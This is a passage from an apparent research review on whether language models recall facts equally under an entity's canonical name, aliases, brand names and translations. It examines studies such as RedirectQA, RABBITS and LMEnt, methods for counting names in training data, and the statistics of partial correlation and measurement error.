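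The translations also changed some names, so Semenov and Sennrich could check whether the way a sentence refers to its subject affects scores. The original Russian prompts put the surname first, as in an official register ("Tolstoi, Lev Nikolaevich"), while Google Translate usually wrote "Lev Nikolaevich Tolstoi". Scores were only 1 to 6 points higher with the more natural order, depending on the type of fact. Scores did not change consistently when Google Translate kept the English title of a book or film instead of using the translated one. Semenov and Sennrich conclude that the phrasing of the subject had no significant effect and that the fluency of the whole sentence mattered more.

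This is compatible with what Nishida and colleagues found. Two orderings of Tolstoy's name share every word, so they resemble RedirectQA's spelling variants more than its pseudonyms. Semenov and Sennrich did not test all of each subject's aliases, because that would have taken too much computation. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the name, because the rest of the sentence changed too. In addition, ranking a list of endings is easier than producing an answer.

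The study's results on fluency are more informative here. They show that rewording the sentence around a name can change accuracy as much as changing the name did in the pilot, at least when the original sentence is ungrammatical. RedirectQA's two English wordings are both fluent, so switching between them probably has a smaller effect, but we can't assume it is negligible.

### Brand names for drugs

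An earlier test of name changes comes from medicine, where most drugs have a generic name, such as acetaminophen, and one or more brand names, such as Tylenol. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, replaced generic names with brand names in two collections of multiple-choice medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. They called the new test RABBITS.

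Much of the work went into finding safe replacements. The researchers began with 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brand names from a US National Library of Medicine database. They discarded brand names that are also ordinary words, such as "today", and those for combinations of several drugs. A physician then chose one brand name for each of the remaining 525 generic names. Two physicians read the altered questions and kept 726, removing any in which the new name made no sense, such as a brand of skin cream in a question about an injection.

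Of the 23 models in the main comparison, 21 did worse with the brand names, by 0.4 to 8.6 percentage points. Llama 3 70B fell from 76.6% to 69.7% and GPT-4o from 90.4% to 87.4%. Gallifant and colleagues summarise the falls as 1 to 10%, with an average of about 4%. The overall decline is clearer than the result for any one model, because some individual results are odd. Gemini 1 Pro improved by four points, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 97% on the original questions, well above the stronger GPT-4o.

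These differences in accuracy don't show how many answers flipped. GPT-4o's three-point drop could mean that, in every hundred answers, three went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, or that ten went from right to wrong and seven from wrong to right. Some changes from wrong to right are almost certain on four-option questions, because a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the exam questions may have been in the models' training data. A model that has memorised a question might fail when one of its words changes. They searched Dolma, an open collection of training text, and found overlaps with 99% of the MedQA test questions and 34% of the MedMCQA ones. But scores fell further on MedMCQA. They think the overlap explains this difference too, presumably because a model that has memorised a question thoroughly can still answer it after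 one word changes. If so, memorisation makes a model less sensitive to the name change, and it is hard to see how it could also be the main cause of the falls.

Their check with OLMo 1.7 7B, a model trained only on Dolma, is inconclusive. It lost three points on MedMCQA and none on MedQA, but its original MedQA score was only 31%, which is close to guessing and had little room to fall. The best support for their view comes from versions of Llama 3 8B with extra medical training. The ordinary model scored 60% on the original questions and lost 7 points when the names changed. Two of the medical versions scored 80% and 85% but lost 14 and 15 points. These larger drops would be expected if part of the improvement came from learning the exam material in its usual wording.

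At least two other explanations fit the drops in score. Brand names are much rarer in training text. In Dolma, the median generic name occurred 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. Brand names also usually lack the endings that reveal a drug's class. Failure to link the two names is a less likely explanation for the larger models, which matched brand and generic names correctly more than 97% of the time in a separate multiple-choice test. RABBITS therefore shows that changing a drug's name can lower scores, but it cannot establish why.

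### Near-miss spellings and the newest models

The models in RABBITS date from 2024 or earlier, and the newest in RedirectQA is Qwen 3, from 2025. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, provide some evidence about later models. In October 2026, they tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on the names of 995 people whose Wikipedia pages were among the previous year's most popular. They also gave the models versions of these names that were a single edit away from the real ones.

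| Model | Recognised the exact name | Matched the near miss to the famous person | Claimed to recognise an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.7% | 66.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.5% | 79.2% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.8% | 95.3% | 19.9% |

These models can identify a famous person even when the name has a wrong letter, but the prompt told them to give a real person with a closely similar name if they recognized no one by the exact name. A user who misspells a name in an ordinary question gives no such hint. The differences between models may partly reflect how readily each one matches an unfamiliar name to a known person, since Gemini 3.8 Flash had both the most matches and the most false recognitions.

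In another part of the study, Wang and Song gave the models short texts that mentioned a person but not the person's occupation, and asked them to label the occupation if the text stated or implied it. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the famous person's occupation from memory in 17% of cases with the exact name and in about 1% with near misses. This difference doesn't show that recall depends on spelling. The near-miss names were meant to belong to other people, and the instructions told the model to use only the text, so leaving the occupation blank was the right response even if the model had recalled it.

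No published study appears to have asked a model released in 2026 for the same fact under both a canonical name and an alias while keeping the rest of the question the same. This leaves the generation of Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 and GPT-5.6 untested, along with later models. RedirectQA tested 13 models, none of which were Claude or Gemini models.

Another limitation is that Nishida and colleagues let most of their models write no more than 15 tokens and marked only the first line, which left little room for reasoning before the answer. A model that reasons in writing could first identify Jack Back as David Guetta and then recall Guetta's occupation. It might recover many of the facts that a short-answer test counts as lost, or it might fail at the first step when the alias is obscure. Running the same pairs with and without room to reason would show which happens more often.

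## Counting names and entities in the training data

Models do worse with aliases on average, and aliases are usually rarer than canonical names. To find out whether rarity explains the worse performance, researchers need to measure how often each name and each entity appears in the training data. They have to use automatic methods because the data contains hundreds of billions of words, but these methods make many of their mistakes on names that are short, rare or ambiguous, as many aliases are.

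### Matching strings and linking mentions

The simplest method is to search the text for a string of characters. The alternative is entity linking, often combined with coreference resolution, in which software works out what expressions such as "she" or "the city" refer to. The two methods can give different counts for "Buffalo", which can mean the city, the animal or the city's American football team, the Buffalo Bills. The table shows which of six invented sentences each method would count as a mention of the city, assuming the searches ignore capitalization and the linking software makes no mistakes.

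| Sentence | "Buffalo" | "Buffalo, New York" | "Buffalo, New York" and its aliases | Linking and coreference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She grew up in Buffalo, New York. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Snow closed every school in Buffalo. | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The mayor promised that the city would rebuild. | No | No | No | Yes |
| Buffalo beat Miami in overtime. | Yes | No | No | No |
| A herd of buffalo crossed the river. | Yes | No | No | No |
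| Tourists call Paris the City of Light. | No | No | Yes | No |

Three of the sentences are about the city. Searching for "Buffalo" finds two of them, along with the sentences about the team and the animal. Searching for the canonical name finds only one. Adding the aliases brings in a sentence about Paris, because "City of Light" is also a nickname for Buffalo and appears in the alias list that Gottesman and colleagues used.

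String matching works on enormous collections. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted names in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the Olmo 3 models. Building the index took seven days on 16 machines with 380 processor cores each. To avoid false matches, they used GPT-4.1 to remove any alias that commonly means something else, such as "us" for the United States. This also loses true matches. For example, it would remove "Buffalo" as an alias for the city, although a local newspaper may hardly ever use the city's full name.

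*Beyond Math and Code* (2026) instead uses a looser match, searching for the main words of two names within a short distance of each other. This method would treat "Greta Almonsen" and "Almonsen, Greta" alike. It helps with small variations, but it still can't connect Greta Almonsen to Vesna Quill, and it can't be used to compare the variants with each other.

### How LMEnt marks each mention

Gottesman and colleagues annotated the whole of English Wikipedia, 3.6 billion tokens, so that researchers can look up which entities each passage mentions. The resulting collection, LMEnt, includes the annotated text and 12 models trained on it. The annotations come from three sources:

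- Wikipedia's own hyperlinks are the most reliable, because editors add them by hand, but editors usually link only the first mention in an article.
- An entity linker called ReFinED finds more names and gives each match a confidence score.
- A coreference program called Maverick groups expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "the Bills", "the team" and "their". The group then takes its entity from any members that the other two sources have identified.

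In the article on the quarterback Josh Allen, this procedure assigns one mention of "Buffalo" to the football team and another to the city. LMEnt contains 400 million mentions of more than seven million entities.

To test the annotations, Gottesman and colleagues looked up 1,000 entities, from rare to common, and compared the results with string searches. They took up to 100 of the passages each method found for each entity and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each one really mentioned the entity. LMEnt's precision, the share of its results that were correct, stayed above 97% however many passages it returned. Precision fell to 84% for a search for the exact canonical name, and to 27% for a search that included aliases and ignored capitalization.

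The researchers were surprised that adding aliases made string searches worse, but the result depends on how they scored the searches. A search for the canonical name and the aliases finds every passage that the canonical name alone finds, so it can't find fewer correct ones. It can still score lower when the comparison uses samples of 100. Suppose the canonical name finds 500 passages, 420 of them correct, and adding aliases raises this to 2,000 passages, 540 of them correct. The samples would then contain about 84 and 27 correct passages, so the first search would score higher. Both searches are poor for counting, because the first misses at least 120 mentions and the second gives a total nearly four times too high. The inflation also varies between aliases, which would distort any comparison between names.

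When the researchers checked 112 of LMEnt's annotations by hand, they found only three errors. In one, the software had linked George Kilroy, a companion of the Australian outlaw Jack Donahue, to a science fiction story. This suggests high precision, but the check can't show how many mentions the software missed, because it covered only mentions the software had found.

LMEnt may also count mentions that teach a model little. The models process long articles in separate chunks, while the annotation software uses the whole article. If a later chunk refers to Josh Allen only as "Allen", LMEnt can still count it as a mention of him, but a model processing that chunk alone may be unable to tell which Allen it is.

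### What LMEnt's counts predict

The 12 models come in three sizes (170 million, 600 million and one billion parameters), and the researchers trained each size for one, two, four and six passes through the text. The best model answered only 7.4% of PopQA's questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often occur together. Pythia-1.4B, which was trained on far more text, scored 8.7% and 67%.

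Accuracy followed how often the subject and answer appeared together more closely than it followed page views. This was true of LMEnt's own models and of three models trained on much broader data, although for those three the Wikipedia counts could only approximate the counts in the training data.

This supports using fact frequency instead of popularity, but the evidence is a correlation in small models. The researchers also note that frequency does not fully explain what a model learns. During training, the one-billion-parameter model learned some facts it had seen fewer than ten times and forgot others it had seen more than a thousand times.

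They also studied whether recall depends on how the training text refers to an entity. They called a mention explicit if it used a name like "Donald Trump", and implicit if it used a pronoun or an expression like "the 47th president". For each fact, they calculated the share of occurrences that mentioned both the subject and the answer explicitly. Among facts that occurred more than ten times, this share was slightly higher for those the model got right, and the gap was larger above a thousand occurrences. The rarest facts showed no difference because the text always named both entities.

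Gottesman and colleagues take this as a sign that the form of a mention affects learning, and they suggest testing it by replacing implicit mentions with explicit ones and training again. Without that experiment, another plausible explanation is that passages naming both entities are more likely to state the fact. The implicit group also mixes aliases with pronouns, so the result cannot show whether a passage about "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" helps a model answer a question about "Pelé".

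### How RedirectQA counted

Nishida and colleagues needed a separate count for each name in the text their models had learned from. They used the Pile, about 300 billion tokens on which the Pythia and OpenSciRef models were trained, and a random 10% of the documents in OLMo Mix 1124, the main training data of OLMo 2. Like Kandpal and colleagues, they found mentions with DBpedia Spotlight, an entity linker from 2011.

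An entity's frequency was the number of mentions that the software linked to it. A name's frequency was the number of those mentions written exactly like the name in the question. So for the city, the count for "Buffalo" leaves out mentions of the animal and mentions that the software recognised as the longer name "Buffalo, New York".

Taking a 10% sample divides every count by about ten. This hardly matters for common names, because the researchers worked with logarithms, and dividing by ten lowers every logarithm by the same amount. It matters more for rare names, because a name that occurs in five documents has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of not appearing in the sample.

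Nishida and colleagues then dropped every case where the entity or the name had a count of zero, which shrank the dataset drastically. They did this because zero has no logarithm, and a zero count may only mean that the software failed to recognise the name.

| | Combinations of a fact and a name | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 30,560 | 14,672 |
| Kept for the Pile | 4,284 (14%) | 2,112 (14%) |
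| Kept for the OLMo Mix sample | 4,356 (14%) | 2,147 (15%) |

The remaining facts still have about two names each, so most probably kept both the canonical name and an alias. But the filter removed the names that appear least often in the training text, and a model's recall might depend most on the name in those cases. It also removed aliases that DBpedia Spotlight doesn't recognize. Some of the zero counts must be software errors, since every entity in RedirectQA has a Wikipedia article and the Pile includes Wikipedia.

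Facts with a count of zero are not always unknown to a model, either. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on Wikipedia and counted the sentences that mention both the subject and the answer of a fact, including under their aliases. In their multiple-choice test, the chance of a correct answer for a fact with a count of x fitted the curve

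p(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

where α describes how efficiently a model learns. For a count of zero, this gives 12%. Christoph and colleagues suggest that their search missed some statements of the facts, or that the models worked out the answers from other things they had learned.

### Errors that affect names more than entities

Linking errors are common even in good software. Bast, Hertel and Prange (2023) compared six linkers on five test collections in *A Fair and In-Depth Evaluation of Existing End-to-End Entity Linking Systems*. ReFinED, the linker used in LMEnt, did best overall. Yet among the mentions it detected, it chose the wrong entity for 17% of partial names, such as a surname alone. It was also wrong for 17.5% of mentions that did not have the name's most common meaning, as when "Buffalo" means the team rather than the city.

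DBpedia Spotlight is probably worse. In the tests reported in *REL* (2020), a newer linker beat it by a large margin.

These errors distort name counts more than entity counts. If the software misses half of the invented singer's 60 mentions as Greta Almonsen, the count for that name falls by 50%, but her entity frequency of 1,000 falls by only 3%. A measure with more random error usually shows a weaker relation to accuracy. If a study finds that entity frequency predicts accuracy better than name frequency, part of the reason may be that the software counts entities with less error than names.

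### Counting a name together with the answer

Neither study reports how often the answer appears near a particular name, which would be the most informative count. Gottesman and colleagues count how often the entity and the answer appear together but combine all of the entity's names, while Nishida and colleagues count each name separately but don't count the answer.

Researchers who count only how often each name appears could misread a result. The singer's rarer name, Greta Almonsen, occurs most often with Bergen. If a model recalled her birthplace better under that name, they could take this as evidence against name-indexed storage, although that hypothesis predicts it.

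The joint count would also pick out names like "V. Quill", which never occurs with Bergen. If a model can give her birthplace when asked about "V. Quill", and is unlikely to have guessed it, it must have used something it learned under another name.

The joint count also lets researchers compare questions about the same name. For example, a researcher could ask for both the birthplace and the occupation of "Vesna Quill", whose name frequency is 900 in both questions. Any difference in accuracy would then have to come from something else, such as how often each answer appears alongside that name in the text. The comparison would need many entities because types of question vary in difficulty.

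LMEnt already has most of what such a count needs. It records where each mention is, and therefore how it is worded, so a researcher could take the chunks that mention both the singer and Bergen and sort them by the name they use for her. The models trained on the same text are available too. Several choices would affect the result:

- *Passages with two names.* "Vesna Quill, born Greta Almonsen in Bergen" supports the fact under both names and also links them, so passages like this need their own category.
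- *Pronouns.* If a chunk introduces her as Vesna Quill and later says "she was born in Bergen", it should count towards "Vesna Quill", although the name and the city are in different sentences.
- *Zeros.* A name that never occurs with the answer gives the clearest test, so researchers can't drop the zeros as Nishida and colleagues did. They would have to check by hand that a sample of them are real.
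- *The size of a passage.* Kandpal and colleagues counted whole documents, Gottesman and colleagues counted chunks, and Christoph and colleagues counted sentences. A smaller passage is more likely to state the fact but misses statements spread over several sentences.

Even an accurate joint count would not show that the text states the fact, since a review of Quill's concert in Bergen also contains both names. The count is also the same whichever direction the fact is stated in, but *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) presents evidence that models recognise a fact more readily when it is stated from a common entity to a rare one than when it is stated in reverse. Researchers should therefore compare names only within questions that go in the same direction.

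### Models whose training data is closed

Researchers can measure correctness flips in any model that answers questions, but they can count names only in training data they can read. Nishida and colleagues therefore left three of their 13 models out of the frequency analysis. For closed models, researchers can use several substitutes for these counts.

When a model's training data isn't public, the most practical substitute is to count in an open collection. Kandpal and colleagues compared five collections, which ranked trivia questions in much the same order by the number of relevant documents. The rank correlations were between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. For GPT-3, Kandpal and colleagues therefore scaled up the counts from a smaller open collection, though they put the results in an appendix because so much about the model was uncertain. Smith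 and colleagues instead used the number of scholarly works on a topic, which also predicted recall in closed models. Neither study tested whether collections agree about rare aliases, where agreement is likely to be worse because the counts are small.

Page views are easier to get but less reliable for rare entities. Mozafari and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.76 between page views and their string counts overall, but only 0.10 among the entities with the lowest counts. The overall correlation is probably too high because they selected only the 200 most common and 200 rarest entities of each type. The correlation for rare entities may understate the relationship, since correlations tend to shrink within a narrow range.

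They also asked two Olmo models which of two entities was more popular, and turned thousands of these judgments into a ranking. The larger model's ranking matched the string counts a little better than page views did, with correlations of 0.80 overall and 0.31 among rare entities. A researcher could ask a closed model the same questions. However, the questions listed each entity's aliases along with its name, so the answers estimate the frequency of the entity rather than of a particular name. Explaining a model's recall by its own familiarity ratings would also be somewhat circular.

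If a developer has released a model's parameters but not its training data, researchers can try to estimate frequencies in the data from the model itself. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) builds on the finding that a simple linear formula can sometimes convert a model's internal representation of a subject into its representation of the answer. These formulas worked better for types of fact whose subjects and answers occurred together more often in the training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a program to estimate counts from how well the formulas worked in OLMo 7B, then applied it to another model, GPT-J.

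For single terms, 65% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. But an estimate could depend heavily on the question. For "Princess Diana", which occurred 27,094 times, the program estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the same fact about Prince Harry. The researchers said its estimates of how often a subject and an answer occur together were barely better than guessing the average, so the method can't yet supply those counts.

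The training data and parameters of a closed model such as Claude are secret, so it is probably safest not to rely on exact counts. A researcher could count names in several open collections and keep only pairs in which one name is far more common than the other in all of them, say by a factor of a hundred. The closed training data is unlikely to reverse a difference that large. Researchers can also select pairs by joint counts, keeping those in which one name often occurs with the answer in every collection and the other almost never does.

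## Separating the effect of the name from the effect of the entity

The count for a name and the count for its entity tend to rise together, so a simple comparison can't show which of the two is associated with correct answers. Nishida and colleagues therefore used partial correlation, which estimates how closely two quantities are related after accounting for a third.

### Correlation and partial correlation

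A correlation coefficient, written r, measures how closely the relation between two quantities follows a straight line. It is 1 when the quantities fit a rising line exactly, 0 when they have no straight-line relation, and −1 when they fit a falling line exactly. Nishida and colleagues used the logarithm of each count, so going from 10 mentions to 100 is the same step as going from 100 to 1,000. Accuracy for each combination of a fact and a name was averaged over the two wordings of the question, so it was 0, 0.5 or 1.

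Pythia-12B's accuracy had a correlation of 0.218 with entity frequency and 0.183 with name frequency. Correlations with right-or-wrong answers are rarely large, so a small value can reflect a sizable difference in accuracy. For example, if a model got 20% of questions right about the rarer half of a set of entities and 40% right about the more common half, the correlation between which half an entity was in and whether the answer was right would also be 0.218.

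To find the partial correlation between entity frequency and accuracy, one draws the straight line that best predicts each of them from name frequency. The differences between the real values and the line are called residuals, and the partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. The same result follows from three ordinary correlations:

r(XY|Z) = (r_XY − r_XZ r_YZ) / √((1 − r_XZ²)(1 − r_YZ²))

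Here X is entity frequency, Y is accuracy and Z is name frequency. Nishida and colleagues don't report r_XZ, the correlation between the two log frequencies, but a value of about 0.56 reproduces both of their partial correlations for Pythia-12B. With this derived value, the partial correlation for entity frequency is

(0.218 − 0.56 × 0.183) / √((1 − 0.56²)(1 − 0.183²)) = 0.116 / 0.815 = 0.142

Swapping the roles of the two frequencies gives the partial correlation for name frequency:

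(0.183 − 0.56 × 0.218) / √((1 − 0.56²)(1 − 0.218²)) = 0.061 / 0.809 = 0.075

The published figure is 0.074, and the small difference comes from rounding.

Under the strong claim, mentions under other names make no difference to questions about "Greta Almonsen", so the partial correlation for entity frequency should be zero. The weak claim predicts that the partial correlation for name frequency is above zero.

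Neither number measures the whole effect of a frequency. Writers mention a famous person more often under every name, so some of the entity's influence may act through name frequency, and the partial correlation leaves that part out. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* explains that the same correlations and the same test apply whether the third quantity is a common cause of the other two or a step between them. Deciding which it is requires other knowledge.

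### Results for canonical names and aliases

In all ten models with public training data, accuracy rose with both entity frequency and name frequency. This held for all names together, for canonical names alone and for aliases alone. The ordinary correlations ranged from 0.138 to 0.244 for entity frequency and from 0.104 to 0.197 for name frequency.

Each cell in the table gives two partial correlations, the first for entity frequency and the second for name frequency. A dagger marks values that don't differ reliably from zero (p ≥ 0.01).

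| Model | All names | Canonical names | Aliases | Aliases seen more than ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.107 / 0.069 | 0.161 / −0.050† | 0.091 / 0.070 | 0.108 / 0.042† |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.107 / 0.076 | 0.124 / −0.008† | 0.114 / 0.051† | 0.133 / 0.028† |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.126 / 0.073 | 0.141 / −0.013† | 0.124 / 0.066 | 0.145 / 0.045† |
| Pythia 12B | 0.142 / 0.074 | 0.148 / −0.009† | 0.146 / 0.064 | 0.165 / 0.053† |
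| OpenSciRef 0.4B | 0.150 / 0.042 | 0.197 / −0.084 | 0.133 / 0.080 | 0.161 / 0.039† |
| OpenSciRef 1.7B | 0.141 / 0.049 | 0.125 / 0.000† | 0.151 / 0.033† | 0.163 / 0.033† |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.132 / 0.049 | 0.182 / −0.069 | 0.125 / 0.084 | 0.140 / 0.081 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.104 / 0.091 | 0.127 / −0.010† | 0.120 / 0.106 | 0.127 / 0.092 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.088 / 0.098 | 0.102 / 0.010† | 0.106 / 0.111 | 0.108 / 0.100 |
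| OLMo 2 32B | 0.064 / 0.083 | 0.113 / −0.032† | 0.065 / 0.114 | 0.071 / 0.100 |

When all names are pooled, name frequency and entity frequency both remain positively related to accuracy in all ten models. The relation is stronger for entity frequency in eight of them.

For canonical names, recall depends on the frequency of the entity. After accounting for that, the frequency of the name adds nothing, except in two of the smaller models, where its effect is reliably negative. For aliases, the frequency of the entity and the frequency of the name usually both matter.

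Many aliases in the data are extremely rare. To check whether those alone produced the results, Nishida and colleagues repeated the analysis with aliases that occurred more than ten times, as shown in the last column. The entity effect remained in all ten models, but the name effect remained only in OLMo 2. In the six Pythia and OpenSciRef models, the name effect shrank or stayed the same and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Among reasonably common aliases, the evidence for the weak claim therefore comes only from the OLMo 2 family.

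### The shift towards names in OLMo 2

For aliases, the partial correlation for entity frequency falls with size across the four OLMo 2 models, from 0.125 to 0.120, 0.106 and 0.065. The partial correlation for name frequency rises from 0.084 in the smallest model to 0.114 in the largest. The two are about equal at 13 billion parameters, and name frequency is the stronger predictor at 32 billion.

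This would be surprising if larger models simply got better at connecting names. It could happen if a larger model has learned most of the facts, even those about fairly rare entities. Entity frequency would then matter less, because it mainly affects whether the model learned the fact, and the remaining failures would mostly involve names that make the fact hard to recall. That would fit shared storage with name-dependent access. But a declining entity effect is also closer to what name-indexed storage predicts, so the trend alone doesn't show which account is right.

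Model size may not explain the OLMo 2 trend, either. In Pythia, the entity value for aliases rises from 0.091 to 0.146 as the models grow, and the OLMo 2 models also differ in how long they trained. The analysis included at least 2,209 aliases, and by a rough calculation, a gap the size of the one at 32 billion parameters (0.114 against 0.065) would arise by chance almost one time in five. The steady fall in the entity value across four sizes is therefore more convincing than the reversal in order at the largest size.

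### Whether the results rule out name-indexed storage

Nishida and colleagues conclude that their results are inconsistent with a model that memorises each name independently. Mentions of an entity under its other names correlate with better answers, which independent memorisation doesn't predict. This is evidence against independent memorisation but doesn't rule it out, because the correlation could arise even if the model never connects the names.

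The effects are also small. For Pythia-12B, entity frequency alone accounts for 4.8% of the variation in accuracy (0.218²), and adding name frequency raises this only to about 5.3%. Many other factors could therefore influence accuracy, and some of them could be related to entity frequency.

#### Canonical names that make up most of the mentions

Nishida and colleagues see the clearest evidence of a connection between names in the results for canonical names, but these are also the names whose frequency is hardest to separate from the entity's. Working back from the published figures for Pythia-12B, as before, gives a correlation of about 0.82 between the log frequencies of canonical names and their entities, compared with about 0.46 for aliases. A high correlation is expected for canonical names because they often supply most of an entity's mentions. A correlation of 0.82 means that about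 two thirds (0.82²) of the variation in one log frequency overlaps with the other, so the partial correlation depends on the remaining third.

That remaining third may have little to do with aliases such as "Jack Back". An article about Josh Allen gives his full name once or twice and then calls him "Allen". If the software links those surnames to him, they raise his entity frequency but not the frequency of "Josh Allen". Among people whose full names are equally frequent, those with more mentions would then be the people with longer discussions. A model with name-indexed storage could learn more facts about them under the full name, because the full name appears earlier in the same passage. This could produce an entity effect for canonical names. It might also explain the negative values for name frequency, because at a given entity frequency, a higher count for the full name would mean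 shorter discussions.

#### Errors in the counts

If software counts names inaccurately, controlling for those counts only partly controls for the names' real frequency. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In simulated data for 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, as it should. Controlling for people's rough ratings of the heat reduced it only to 0.33, which would wrongly suggest that ice cream sales have their own effect on deaths.

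Larger samples make such false findings more likely because they let a test detect the small relation that remains. In one scenario with 3,000 observations, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that a standard test would find a non-existent effect 48% of the time with a noisy measure and 16% of the time with a fairly good one. It should do so only 5% of the time. RedirectQA's frequency analysis has more than 4,000 observations, so statistical significance alone does little to rule out a false finding.

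One can estimate how bad the counts would have to be. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences. Suppose that only the true frequency of the name affects accuracy, and that the errors in the two counts are unrelated. The reliability of the name counts that would produce the published correlations is then

reliability = r_XZ × r_YZ / r_XY

For Pythia-12B, this gives 0.56 × 0.183 / 0.218 = 0.47 for all names and 0.34 for aliases alone. About two thirds of the variation in the measured alias counts would therefore have to be error. If a typical alias count differed from the average by a factor of ten, the software would typically have to be wrong by a factor of six or seven.

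Errors that large are plausible for some aliases but less so for the typical one. The check on aliases seen more than ten times removes the smallest counts, which chance affects most, yet the required reliability stays at about 0.35. This supports Nishida and colleagues' interpretation. However, name frequency is only a rough proxy for how often the text states the fact under that name.

The same problem affects the evidence for the weak claim. If only entity frequency mattered, errors in the entity counts could still make name frequency look important. For Pythia-12B's aliases, a reliability of 0.62 would be enough to do this, a much less demanding condition. Correctness flips are better evidence that the name matters, since the entity is the same in both questions, but they don't show that the name's frequency is the reason.

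#### Aliases that resemble the canonical name

A model could answer a question about "Kevin James Kiermaier" just because that name shares most of its tokens with the more common "Kevin Kiermaier". Accuracy for the rare name would then rise with entity frequency, because most mentions of the entity use the common name.

This is perhaps the most serious objection, since nearly a third of the aliases in RedirectQA are spelling variants and many of the others keep a surname. If name-indexed storage means that the model stores facts separately for every exact string, even help from similar strings refutes it. In a more reasonable version, similar strings would share facts, and the frequency results don't test that version.

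To test it, researchers would need the partial correlations for aliases that share no words with the canonical name, such as most pseudonyms. Nishida and colleagues don't report frequency results by type of alias, and they may have too little data to do so. If the 374 redirects from pseudonyms survived the filter for zero counts at the average rate, about 50 remain, but detecting a partial correlation like Pythia-12B's 0.146 would require several hundred.

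#### Answers guessed from the type of entity

A model may also answer correctly by guessing. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a model that predicts Enrico Fermi was born in Rome because his name sounds Italian. Guessing could produce an entity effect if the answers that models guess tend to be true of frequently mentioned entities. For example, if the people mentioned most in English texts are disproportionately American actors, a model that answers "actor" or "the United States" whenever it is unsure would be right more often about frequently mentioned people, whatever name the question used. The correlations also combine all 16 types of fact, some of which are easier to guess than others.

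*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) separates correct predictions that come from exact recall from those that come from guesswork or from shortcuts, such as clues in a person's name. Nishida and colleagues didn't sort RedirectQA's answers this way, so it isn't clear how much of the entity effect would remain if only recalled facts were counted.

Comparing names within each fact would avoid several of these problems for the weak claim. For each fact that kept both a canonical name and an alias, researchers could subtract the accuracy under one name from the accuracy under the other and check whether the difference correlates with the difference in log name frequency. The entity, the fact and the correct answer are the same under both names, so the effects of entity frequency and lucky defaults would largely cancel out, though the effects of clues in the names themselves would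 remain.

### Names in different languages

Translations offer another way to study names, since "France" and "法国" are two names for one country. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo 1.7 7B about 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages. For each language, they counted the training documents that contain both the subject and the answer as written in that language. This is close to a count of how often a name appears with the answer, which RedirectQA lacks, but here the answer and the rest of the question change language along with the name.

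Across all the languages, the correlation between log frequency and the probability of recall was 0.93. It was weak early in training but reached 0.95 after about 125 billion tokens. The 0.93 can't be compared directly with Pythia-12B's 0.218, because it describes the share of facts recalled at each frequency rather than single answers, and averaging over many facts removes most of the variation between them.

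The model also recalled facts that were infrequent in the language of the question. For each language, Liu and colleagues found the document count that best separated recalled facts from the others, and they studied the recalled facts below that cut-off. They attribute most of these to transfer from English, where the same facts are usually more frequent. The cut-offs range from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic, so an "infrequent" fact in Arabic can appear in thousands of documents. Frequency also did little to predict individual answers in Arabic, where the cut-off rule was right for 83% of facts, the same share as a rule that always predicts failure.

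If facts transfer between languages only when their names look the same in both, transfer is weak evidence that models connect different names for an entity. Liu and colleagues compared the spelling of the answers. In the four other languages that use the Latin alphabet, only 47 of the 1,060 infrequent recalled facts had an answer spelled exactly as in English. In the seven languages with other scripts, none of the 1,723 did. Facts can therefore transfer even when the answer is spelled differently.

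Liu and colleagues found few infrequent facts whose subject and answer are both spelled as in English, and they take this as support for a deeper connection between the languages. The test is weaker than it looks, because the other language's count for such a fact includes all the English documents, which almost guarantees that few of these facts will be infrequent. They also didn't separately test the spelling of the subject, which is what corresponds to an alias in RedirectQA. They did remove facts for which both subject and answer matched another language, and the relation between frequency and recall remained.

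Similar spelling seems to help. Recall in languages that use the Latin alphabet kept improving for longer during training and gained from transfer across more types of fact. Turkish followed this pattern even though it belongs to a different language family from English, while recall in Greek, which is more closely related to English, stopped improving early. A Turkish name such as "Bulgaristan" shares much of its spelling with "Bulgaria", so the benefit resembles the effect of spelling variants.

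Transfer between scripts would be better evidence that a model connects different names, but guessing may explain part of it. The infrequent facts that the model recalled were concentrated in types with few possible answers, such as continents and religions. A model that understands a Korean question about a country's continent has a good chance of guessing the answer. Liu and colleagues do report that the model's internal representations of prompts were closer to those of the English versions for these facts than for infrequent facts it got wrong. But the representations for the facts it got wrong also moved closer to English during training, without the model learning those facts.

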